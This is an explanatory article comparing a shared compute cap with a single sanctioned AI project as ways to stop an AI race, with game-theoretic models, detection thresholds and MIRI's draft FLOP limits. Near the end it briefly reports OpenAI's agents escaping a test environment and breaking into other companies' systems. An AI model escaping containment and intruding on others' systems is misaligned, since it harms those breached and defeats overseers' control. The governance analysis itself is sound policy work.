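# Stopping an AI race: one sanctioned project or shared limits on many developers

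## What are the two proposals, and how do they differ?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states give up caution for speed because they fear that a rival will get there first. Proposals to stop one are mostly of two kinds. A shared cap lets many developers continue but holds all of them below a common limit. A sanctioned monopoly gives the most advanced work to one authorised project and forbids it to everyone else. Three of OpenAI's founders raised both options in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), suggesting that major governments could set up a project for many current efforts to join, or that the world could agree to limit how much the most capable systems improve each year. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can compete with people in every kind of mental work.

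### What it takes to train a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the network text, images or practice tasks, measures how far its output falls short, adjusts the weights a little, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms (the methods of training) and computing power, known as compute.

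Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers counts as one operation. It measures an amount of computation, not a speed. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At that rate, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to complete the Grok 4 run, and 100,000 of them working perfectly would need about two months.

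Developers connect chips by the tens of thousands, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Few organisations can pay for that. By the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and the totals include chips used to serve customers as well as for research and training. These organisations are frontier developers, meaning they can train systems at or near the most capable level of the day.

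Chips matter for policy because governments can control them more easily than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Sastry and colleagues point out that a large cluster of chips draws enough power to attract notice, that its owner can keep others from using it, that its output is easy to count, and that only a handful of companies can design and make the hardware. Most proposals of both kinds therefore set their thresholds in FLOP or in chips.

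A FLOP count is a proxy for what people worry about, a model's capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes compute thresholds as a useful first filter, because more training compute tends to bring more capability. It also reports disagreement over whether to count only the main training run or to include later refinement and the compute used to run the model. The capability that a given amount of compute produces also rises over time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that even a compute limit below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development, since better data and methods would keep improving the models. The alternative is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which development must stop or meet further conditions. It targets capability directly, but capability is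 harder to measure than compute.

### Races between companies and between states

"The AI race" can refer to competition between companies or between states, above all the United States and China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow down on their own, and who want governments, rivals or outside bodies to restrain the whole field. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to racing to AGI. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of the leading laboratories quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

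A government that merged its own companies into a single project would stop them racing each other, but it might do so in order to race harder against other countries. "Race" may not be the right word. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that the parties are moving fast but doubts that this serves even their selfish interests.

### A monopoly is a cap with one exemption

A shared cap is a ceiling on AI development that applies to every developer. It is called a compute cap when it limits training compute or the number of chips. A sanctioned monopoly allows one authorised project to develop AI beyond a limit that binds everyone else.

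The definitions of the two proposals overlap more than their names suggest. Both limit what developers may do, measured in FLOP or by some test of ability. A shared cap sets the same limit for every developer, while a sanctioned monopoly sets the same limit for every developer except the project, which has a higher limit or none. Lowering the project's limit to the common level would turn the monopoly into a shared cap.

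*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international facility for advanced AI and a worldwide moratorium on all other training runs above a set amount of compute. In the same year, Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision is a global compute cap. Both proposals would ban outside developers from training above a compute limit.

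Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, one of those that Scholefield and colleagues review, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could develop them above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The exemption would let the laboratory use up to 250 times as much training compute as anyone else, but its limit would still be a twentieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A monopoly does not require an especially low limit for outsiders. Miotti and Wasil set their cap at 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold above which only Bilge's laboratory could develop models.

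The two camps disagree about whether one project should be exempt from the limits. Both proposals require finding the chips, monitoring their use and dealing with cheats. Supporters of a monopoly must also show why anyone should be allowed to exceed the limits, by how much, and why only one project should be. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that evaluating a finished system comes too late, because a model may gain dangerous abilities during training. They want constant oversight inside one facility, with the means to abort a training run.

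### Three separate choices

People who argue about "a pause" or "a single project" tend to conflate three questions: how many developers may work at the frontier, whether even those developers must stay under a ceiling, and who enforces the rules.

The proposals differ first in the number of developers. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a scenario called Plan A, in which several companies in several countries move slowly towards superintelligence under a verified deal, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how this would work. Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise at the same time and by the same amount. This stage is pacing, which means slowing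 the rise in capability without halting it. In the mid-2030s the two countries would halt at systems about as able as the most gifted humans, and spend roughly a decade using them to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Neither stage requires the companies to merge.

A single project need not be under any ceiling. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note, proposes a body modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so as to be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments, and it would decide when to do so. MAGIC is more cautious, since it would stop building whenever it could not prove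 its current models safe, but it too would be applying the limit to itself. In Bilge's proposal, the treaty fixes the upper threshold in advance.

Any of these can include enforcement. Finke assumes a treaty whose members cannot switch off each other's data centres, so a member that cheated would mainly lose reputation. Finke contrasts this with designs in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes a range from one country imposing restraint on the rest to every country joining voluntarily.

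Leaving enforcement aside, the other two choices give five combinations.

| Arrangement | Who may work at the frontier | Does a ceiling bind them? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | Anyone with the chips and the skill | No | Roughly the present situation |
| Many developers under a ceiling | Any developer that keeps the rules | Yes, the same for all | Plan A, in the account by Astral Codex Ten |
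| One developer without a ceiling | The sanctioned project | Only its own decisions | The Intelsat-style project in the note by Forethought |
| One developer under a ceiling | The sanctioned project | Yes, higher than the line for others | Bilge's laboratory, in the review by Scholefield and colleagues |
| Ban on all | Nobody | Yes, and nobody may pass it | Anthony Aguirre's call never to build certain capabilities, cited by Finke |

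A ban on frontier work by all developers is a shared limit set at or below the level of today's systems and kept there. If the limit is set higher, or rises on a schedule, many developers can work within it. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that comes close to such a ban, although they intend the halt to last only until development can proceed safely.

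### Whose monopoly, and who inspects

A monopoly can be national or international. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a national one, in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The government can outlaw rivals at home, but it has no legal power over laboratories in other countries, such as China.

An international project has several governments behind it, but the term covers many different arrangements. In Forethought's version, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. China could join but would not be a founder. Countries that stayed out but agreed to stop frontier training would get a share of the equity and cheap access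 to the models, while those that refused would lose AI-related trade. The project's legal monopoly would therefore cover its members, and it would depend on these incentives to limit development elsewhere. If China declined to join, states could keep racing even after the project had ended the race among its members.

Whether the authority itself builds AI also matters. Besides two ways of coordinating development, OpenAI's 2023 post proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Such an agency could allow or halt development without owning a model. Carlsmith compares it to the American aviation regulator, which certifies aircraft without making any or limiting the country to one manufacturer. He is less hopeful about this arrangement between hostile states, because there is no neutral party that both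 would trust with their technical secrets. MAGIC also separates building from enforcement. Its consortium would build AI, while member governments would make cloud-computing providers block large training runs by anyone else.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a government lets any licensed firm train beyond the line, but the licence conditions are so costly that only one firm meets them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developing a state-of-the-art model often costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Adding strict safety and security rules to those costs could well leave only one firm able to qualify.

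By the definitions above, a single licensed firm is a sanctioned monopoly only if the authority would turn away a second firm that met the same conditions. If the second firm would be entitled to a licence, the system is legally open, even though only one firm has a licence so far. That firm has as much power as a monopolist in the meantime, which is a good reason to look at who wrote the conditions. But the effect on the race is different, because rivals have a reason to hurry only if they can still qualify. In either case, there is a ceiling only if the rules also limit how far the licence-holder may train.

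A joint project that tolerates competitors is also hard to classify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies that would not ban private firms from frontier training. That alone would make the partnership one more competitor in an open race, even with many governments funding it. But the proposal also allows for chipmakers to sell the most advanced chips to the partnership preferentially, and at some point exclusively. Exclusive sales would make the partnership the single sanctioned project, because other firms could legally train frontier models but couldn't buy the hardware. Governments would in effect be limiting every other developer by chips instead of FLOP. Forethought's note treats a legal ban and exclusive chip sales as equivalent for its purposes, since it calls for a monopoly "de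 facto or de jure". Preferential sales wouldn't create a monopoly, because rivals could still buy the remaining chips and keep competing.

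## Why do developers race, and what would make them stop?

Developers can believe that a race endangers everyone and still have good reason to keep racing. By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the usual term for the companies' situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. In that situation, promises to slow down are worth little unless somebody enforces them.

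AI development may instead resemble a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each prefers to stay if the other stays, and leaves only out of fear that the other will leave. In that game, a promise and some evidence that the rival is keeping it may be enough to keep both sides cooperating. Which game best describes AI development therefore affects how much enforcement a cap or a monopoly would need, and researchers have built several formal models to find out. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone.

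### Skimping on safety to come first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

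Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). It rises with the number of teams, n, and their enmity, e, and falls as μ grows, because cutting safety rarely decides a race between teams of very different ability.

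Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge adds to the danger. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. With total enmity (e = 1) and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
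|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would cut the 60% to 20%.

Adding teams makes a race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Both the risk and the reduction are small, and Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging groups to merge.

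A more serious gap for anyone weighing a cap is that the model has no outcome in which every team holds back. Teams choose how careful to be but not whether to go ahead, and one of them always builds the AI.

### Would a country restrain itself if its rival did?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the usual case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, the paper argues, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, losing control of the system would be catastrophic, and whoever did control it could overpower their own country's institutions. A state that took these risks seriously would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

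Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10 for each state and a mutual race at 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the intended order is clear from the text.) Each state does best by doing what the other does, which makes this a stag hunt. A state that expects its rival to restrain with probability p gets 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should restrain whenever p is above 1/9, about 11%. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

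*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always makes a state less secure. The formula has no term for catastrophe because the paper considers defeat by a rival an immediate danger and misaligned AI a prospective one. The two papers disagree more about what governments fear than about game theory, and modeling can't resolve that disagreement.

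### Carlsmith's example, worked through

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gives an example in which a country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Comparing these options also requires values for the outcomes in which humanity survives, which Carlsmith does not give. Let extinction be worth 0 and a world order led by the country itself be worth 1. Let r be the value of an order led by the rival, and let m be the value of the shared order that follows if both go slowly, with m between r and 1. All these probabilities and values are illustrative.

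Suppose the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 0.9 × m to the country, and rushing is worth 0.5 × 1. Restraint is better when

0.9m > 0.5, so m > 0.56.

Suppose instead that the rival rushes. Yielding is worth 0.4r. If the country rushes too, and each side is equally likely to be first, it can expect

½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4r = 0.25 + 0.2r.

That is more than 0.4r whenever r is below 1.25, which includes every r below 1. So a country that prefers its own order to its rival's should never yield to a rival that is already rushing.

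| | Rival restrains | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 0.9m | 0.4r |
| Country rushes | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2r |

If m is above 0.56, the countries are in a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other's choice to hold back or rush. If m is lower, each does best by rushing whatever the other does. With m = 0.4 and r = 0.2, for example, they face a prisoner's dilemma: mutual restraint is worth 0.36 to each country and a mutual rush only 0.29, but either can get 0.5 by rushing while the other holds back. At m = 0.3, mutual restraint is worth less than a mutual rush (0.27 against 0.29), so the countries would gain nothing by agreeing to hold back.

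If a country values a shared order at the average of its own order and its rival's, then m = (1 + r)/2, which exceeds 0.56 once r exceeds 0.11. On that assumption, only countries that think a rival's victory almost as bad as extinction face a prisoner's dilemma. For m to be as low as 0.4, a country must think sharing control is worse than a coin toss for sole control, perhaps because it expects the arrangement to collapse.

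A stag hunt can still end in a race if the players don't trust each other. With r = 0.2 and m = 0.6, a country should restrain only if it is at least 84% sure that its rival will. If m rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to 49%. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs imply a threshold of only 11% because they make mutual restraint ten times as good as a mutual race. Carlsmith concludes from stag hunts that a government that announces its rival is bound to defect, and rushes for that reason, may cause the rival to defect.

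The example may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a mutual rush is only as dangerous as whichever project finishes first. Carlsmith notes that two projects could fail separately. If both are built and their failures are independent, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and a mutual rush is worth 0.1 + 0.1r. Yielding is then better whenever r is above one third. If m is also above 0.56, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does.

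### When one country is ahead

Both countries face the same payoffs in that example. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country is ahead. Each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on how bad losing control would be compared with the benefit of a safe win, the size of the lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain they are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

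If losing control of AI would do enough harm, both states pause without needing assurance that the other will. If the harm would be somewhat smaller, they are in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if it expects the other to. If the harm would be small, both race, and this is hardest to avoid when they are level, because a little corner-cutting could then decide the result. When one state has a clear lead and the harm would be moderate, the leader would rather pause, since it is likely to win anyway, but the laggard races even if the leader is willing to pause, because it sees a small chance of overtaking a careful opponent.

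People seem to behave like this too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that participants responded to their opponent's earlier moves. The game was simplified, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be among companies or states. But it does suggest that the losing side is the one to worry about under any agreement.

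### How likely must a cheat be to get caught?

Enforcement can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Go back to m = 0.4, where both countries are better off restraining but each is tempted to rush. Suppose they sign an agreement, and inspectors catch and stop a secret rush with probability q. A country that gets caught returns to the shared slow path, worth 0.36, and pays a penalty of 0.1, which leaves it with 0.26. A country that escapes detection gets 0.5. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

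0.36 ≥ 0.5(1 − q) + 0.26q

0.24q ≥ 0.14

q ≥ 0.58.

The agreement therefore needs a detection chance of about 58%, though that figure depends heavily on the illustrative inputs. The required chance is the gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty for being caught, here 0.14/(0.14 + 0.1). Raising the penalty to 0.3 lowers the required chance to 32%. With no penalty, detection would have to be certain, because a country caught cheating would lose nothing.

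*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example of a pause between two countries in which a chance of about 32% of detecting a breakout in time is enough to deter it. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a breakout that goes unanswered is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it. If the breakout is detected in time, the rival restarts development and both countries are back in the race. A country that breaks out therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, which puts the threshold at 0.7/2.2. This deterrent works only if the rival really would restart. In the example it would, because racing is worth more to it than waiting while the other side advances.

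Each percentage is the point at which a government that calculates as the model assumes would no longer expect to gain from cheating. The percentages don't measure safety, since a government that cheated anyway at Gan's threshold would succeed 68% of the time. Whatever means inspectors use, they must also discover the cheating early enough for a response to matter.

Inspection reveals how far each side has got, and Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing is the only one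 when it is high, and either is possible in between. Temporarily hiding new capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

The models reach different results because their players can use the information differently. In the 2013 model, each team sets its precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only makes it cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's move, and expecting a response keeps both of them slow. Openness is therefore more likely to help once developers have an agreement, or at least a habit of restraint, that it can protect.

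### Fewer racers, or less to gain from speed

In these models, a monopoly reduces the number of racers, while a shared cap keeps the number the same but reduces what each racer gains from speed. A developer gains little by reaching the cap first if it can't go past it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares them directly. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that beats human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing to spend on making its models more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it postpones the laboratory's earnings and lowers its chance of winning a commercial prize. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated hazard by at least

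N × d + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of laboratories, d the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own fraction of the danger it adds. The second is the pull of the prize.

With three laboratories, the sum is 8.3% a month. Under a rule that binds all of them, the threshold is only d, which is 0.25%, because a shared delay doesn't lose anyone the prize. The formula also gives 0.25% for a single laboratory (N = 1). In this model, a single laboratory and many laboratories under a binding rule therefore move at the same speed.

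| Arrangement | Months to get through the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing, with an early lead half as decisive | 29 | 49% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 | 47% |
| Three, with no prize for arriving early | 55 | 12% |
| Three under a common rule with no time limit | 69 | 6% |

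These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fits the rest of the model to it. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the unlimited common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

The model's comparisons between remedies matter more than its exact risk levels. Removing one of three laboratories reduces risk about as much as halving the advantage of an early lead, but either reduces it far less than ending the race, so a merger that leaves two rivals is much less effective than a monopoly. A common rule that can delay development by only a year does barely better than two laboratories racing. When all the laboratories move at the same pace, risk in this model depends only on that pace, so the better remedy is the one that can keep development slow for longer.

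One laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk less than a common rule does. If one of the three slows to the speed set by the common rule, the other two slow only partway to it, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of those resources from safety to speed, which favours consolidation. But consolidation, limits on resources and mechanisms that let firms commit themselves can each improve welfare in some environments but not in others.

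A cap between states has to hold even when one of them wants to leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning. The smaller that improvement, the lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. In the detection calculation, suppose a chip shortage meant that even an undetected rush succeeded only half the time, and otherwise left the country with the 0.36 it would have had anyway. The expected gain from cheating would fall from 0.14 to 0.07, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 58% to 41%.

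A monopoly reduces N only as far as its authority extends, so an American project with a Chinese competitor still leaves two racers.

### Three objections to the models

Some players don't believe in the danger. Carlsmith points out that such a player fits neither game, because it will rush whatever others do and would not want a universal slowdown even if offered one. Suppose a government puts the risk of extinction at 5% whether anyone rushes or not. If its rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.95 to the government and restraint is worth 0.95m, so it rushes for any m below 1. With m = 0.4 and the same penalty of 0.1, deterring it requires an 85% chance of detection instead of 58%. Roussel and colleagues argue from expert statements, government action and opinion polls that disbelief is receding, but polls are weak evidence of how a head of government would act in a crisis. Disbelief is also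 a problem for a single sanctioned project, because leaders who see no danger have no reason to be careful, even without a rival to fear.

The two-player models may also be too simple. Roussel and colleagues defend using two players by arguing that very few states have the computing power and talent to compete. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, reports that its main result holds with more players. But trust gets harder to sustain as the number of players grows. In one stag hunt, a country needs to be 84% sure that everyone else will hold back. A single rival that holds back 90% of the time is reliable enough, but two such rivals deciding independently are not, because both hold back only 81% of the time. This is one reason to have fewer developers, even under a cap.

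The last objection is that competition can reward caution. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes most existing models for assuming a winner-takes-all race, when several AI systems may continue to share the market. It adds that many of the worst harms could fall first on a system's own developers and users, and asks whether customers' trust and public scandals might change what developers do. Gan's laboratory model cannot test this because it leaves customer revenue out of the payoffs. At least one incident appears to have changed a developer's behavior. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into other companies' systems, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios.

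If developers reliably lost customers or were embarrassed when their work was unsafe, they would gain less from speed, much as they would under a cap, but without a treaty or inspectors. But OpenAI paused after a public failure that did limited damage. Developers get no such warning of a danger that stays hidden until it is too late to respond, and customers cannot punish them for a risk they never learn about.

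## How would a shared cap work?

A cap removes the reward for speed only if developers can't evade it, so it must limit something inspectors can measure. Proposed measures include the number of operations in a training run, the number of chips in one place, the total computing a company uses for research, and the abilities of the finished model. Some proposals would keep the limit fixed, while others would let it rise.

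Governments have already used operation counts to regulate AI. Under the EU's AI Act, as Scholefield and colleagues report, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is classed as having "systemic risk". A 2023 order by President Biden, since rescinded, made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap would set at least one limit that developers may not exceed, whereas these thresholds only add duties for developers who exceed them.

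### A limit on each training run

The most complete draft of a shared cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Its rules for a training run depend on the run's size.

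| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

Post-training is further training of a model that has finished its initial training. The draft also counts all new training of models that predate the agreement as post-training.

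Suppose a company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Its government submits the plan, the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP to a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and either can demand changes. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, which keeps out new techniques. During the run, the agency can ask for saved copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and order a pause if they show worrying abilities.

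Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is banned. The agency's director-general can make exceptions for work that seems safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, but either the United States or China can veto them. The director-general can also change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the same two countries, agrees to keep it.

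People could go on using existing models, however much compute went into them. Developers have published the weights of many such models, and nobody can take them back. Post-training would have a lower limit, one five-thousandth of the compute that went into Grok 4, to stop anyone from turning an old model into a much stronger one. The definitions don't specify whether two successive runs on the same model count together toward that limit, although inspectors could refuse the second.

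Counting FLOP also requires a rule about precision. A chip works faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't gain extra allowance by changing the number format.

Outsiders can't reliably measure a model's training compute. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. On models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴, the threshold the MIRI team proposes for its ban. Enforcing a cap therefore requires access to the developer's records or to the chips.

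### Why the limits are so low

All the leading developers have already trained models far above the threshold of the proposed ban. The table compares some well-known models with that threshold and with the much higher cap that Anthony Aguirre proposed in the same year. The figures for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 are rough estimates.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with MIRI's ban (10²⁴) | Compared with Aguirre's cap (10²⁷) |
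|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 times | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 times | 15% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times | 50% |

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

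MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice. It says that nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence, or an AI able to do AI research by itself. Developers have formulas, called scaling laws, that predict from small experiments how well a model from a larger training run will guess the next piece of text, but nobody has a reliable way to convert that into a prediction of dangerous abilities. The formulas also assume fixed methods and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI calls its own ban a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP, with the methods available when the agreement starts, is too little to produce superintelligence.

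The team left a wide margin because of this ignorance. In 2025 it did not consider frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought AI might be able to do frontier research on its own within a couple of years. It also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, during which better methods would let developers train more capable models with 10²⁴ FLOP. Larger training runs are easier to notice, which was a reason to set the limit higher, but the team gave this little weight.

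The lower line, 10²² FLOP, has a more practical basis. Models trained with that much compute have so far looked harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to use that much by accident. By monitoring everything between the two lines, the agency would also see whether developers were getting more out of the same compute despite the restrictions on research.

These are good reasons for a wide margin, but not for 10²⁴ in particular. A ban at 10²⁵ would also have been well below the frontier, and the team says it isn't committed to its numbers. But the level chosen does affect the race. A run at 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, so many firms could reach the ceiling, and the richest developers could no longer get ahead by training on a larger scale. At the same price per operation, a run at Aguirre's cap would cost about a billion dollars. Only a few companies could afford one, and they could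 still race one another to the cap.

### What sixteen chips can do

A limit on training means little if anyone can train in secret, so the draft restricts chips as well. A company may own as many as it likes, but any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Smaller sets can stay where they are. The chip limit and the limits on training are connected by time:

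time = FLOP limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. They take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

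Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the reporting rule within weeks, but would need years to complete a forbidden run from scratch. The limit on post-training is easier to break than the limit on training from scratch. The same 16 chips could use 10²³ FLOP to post-train an old model with public weights in about six months, or in ten weeks under the faster assumptions.

The chip limit also has to change when the training limits do. If the agency lowered its main ban to 10²³ FLOP to make up for better methods, an unmonitored cluster could reach it in six months instead of five years. To restore the five-year wait, the agency would have to monitor any set of chips above 1.6 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so that limit would cover a room with about five to sixteen PCs.

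Splitting up a large cluster is another way to evade the rule. A hundred hidden sites with 16 chips each would have 1,600 chips in total, and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they worked together without losing speed. The draft therefore treats chips that share a workload as one cluster, even when they are in different buildings. It also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

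The chip limit does not slow training in declared facilities. OpenAI's roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, used for one run at 40% utilisation, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 25 minutes. The cap in those facilities therefore depends entirely on inspectors knowing what the chips are being used for.

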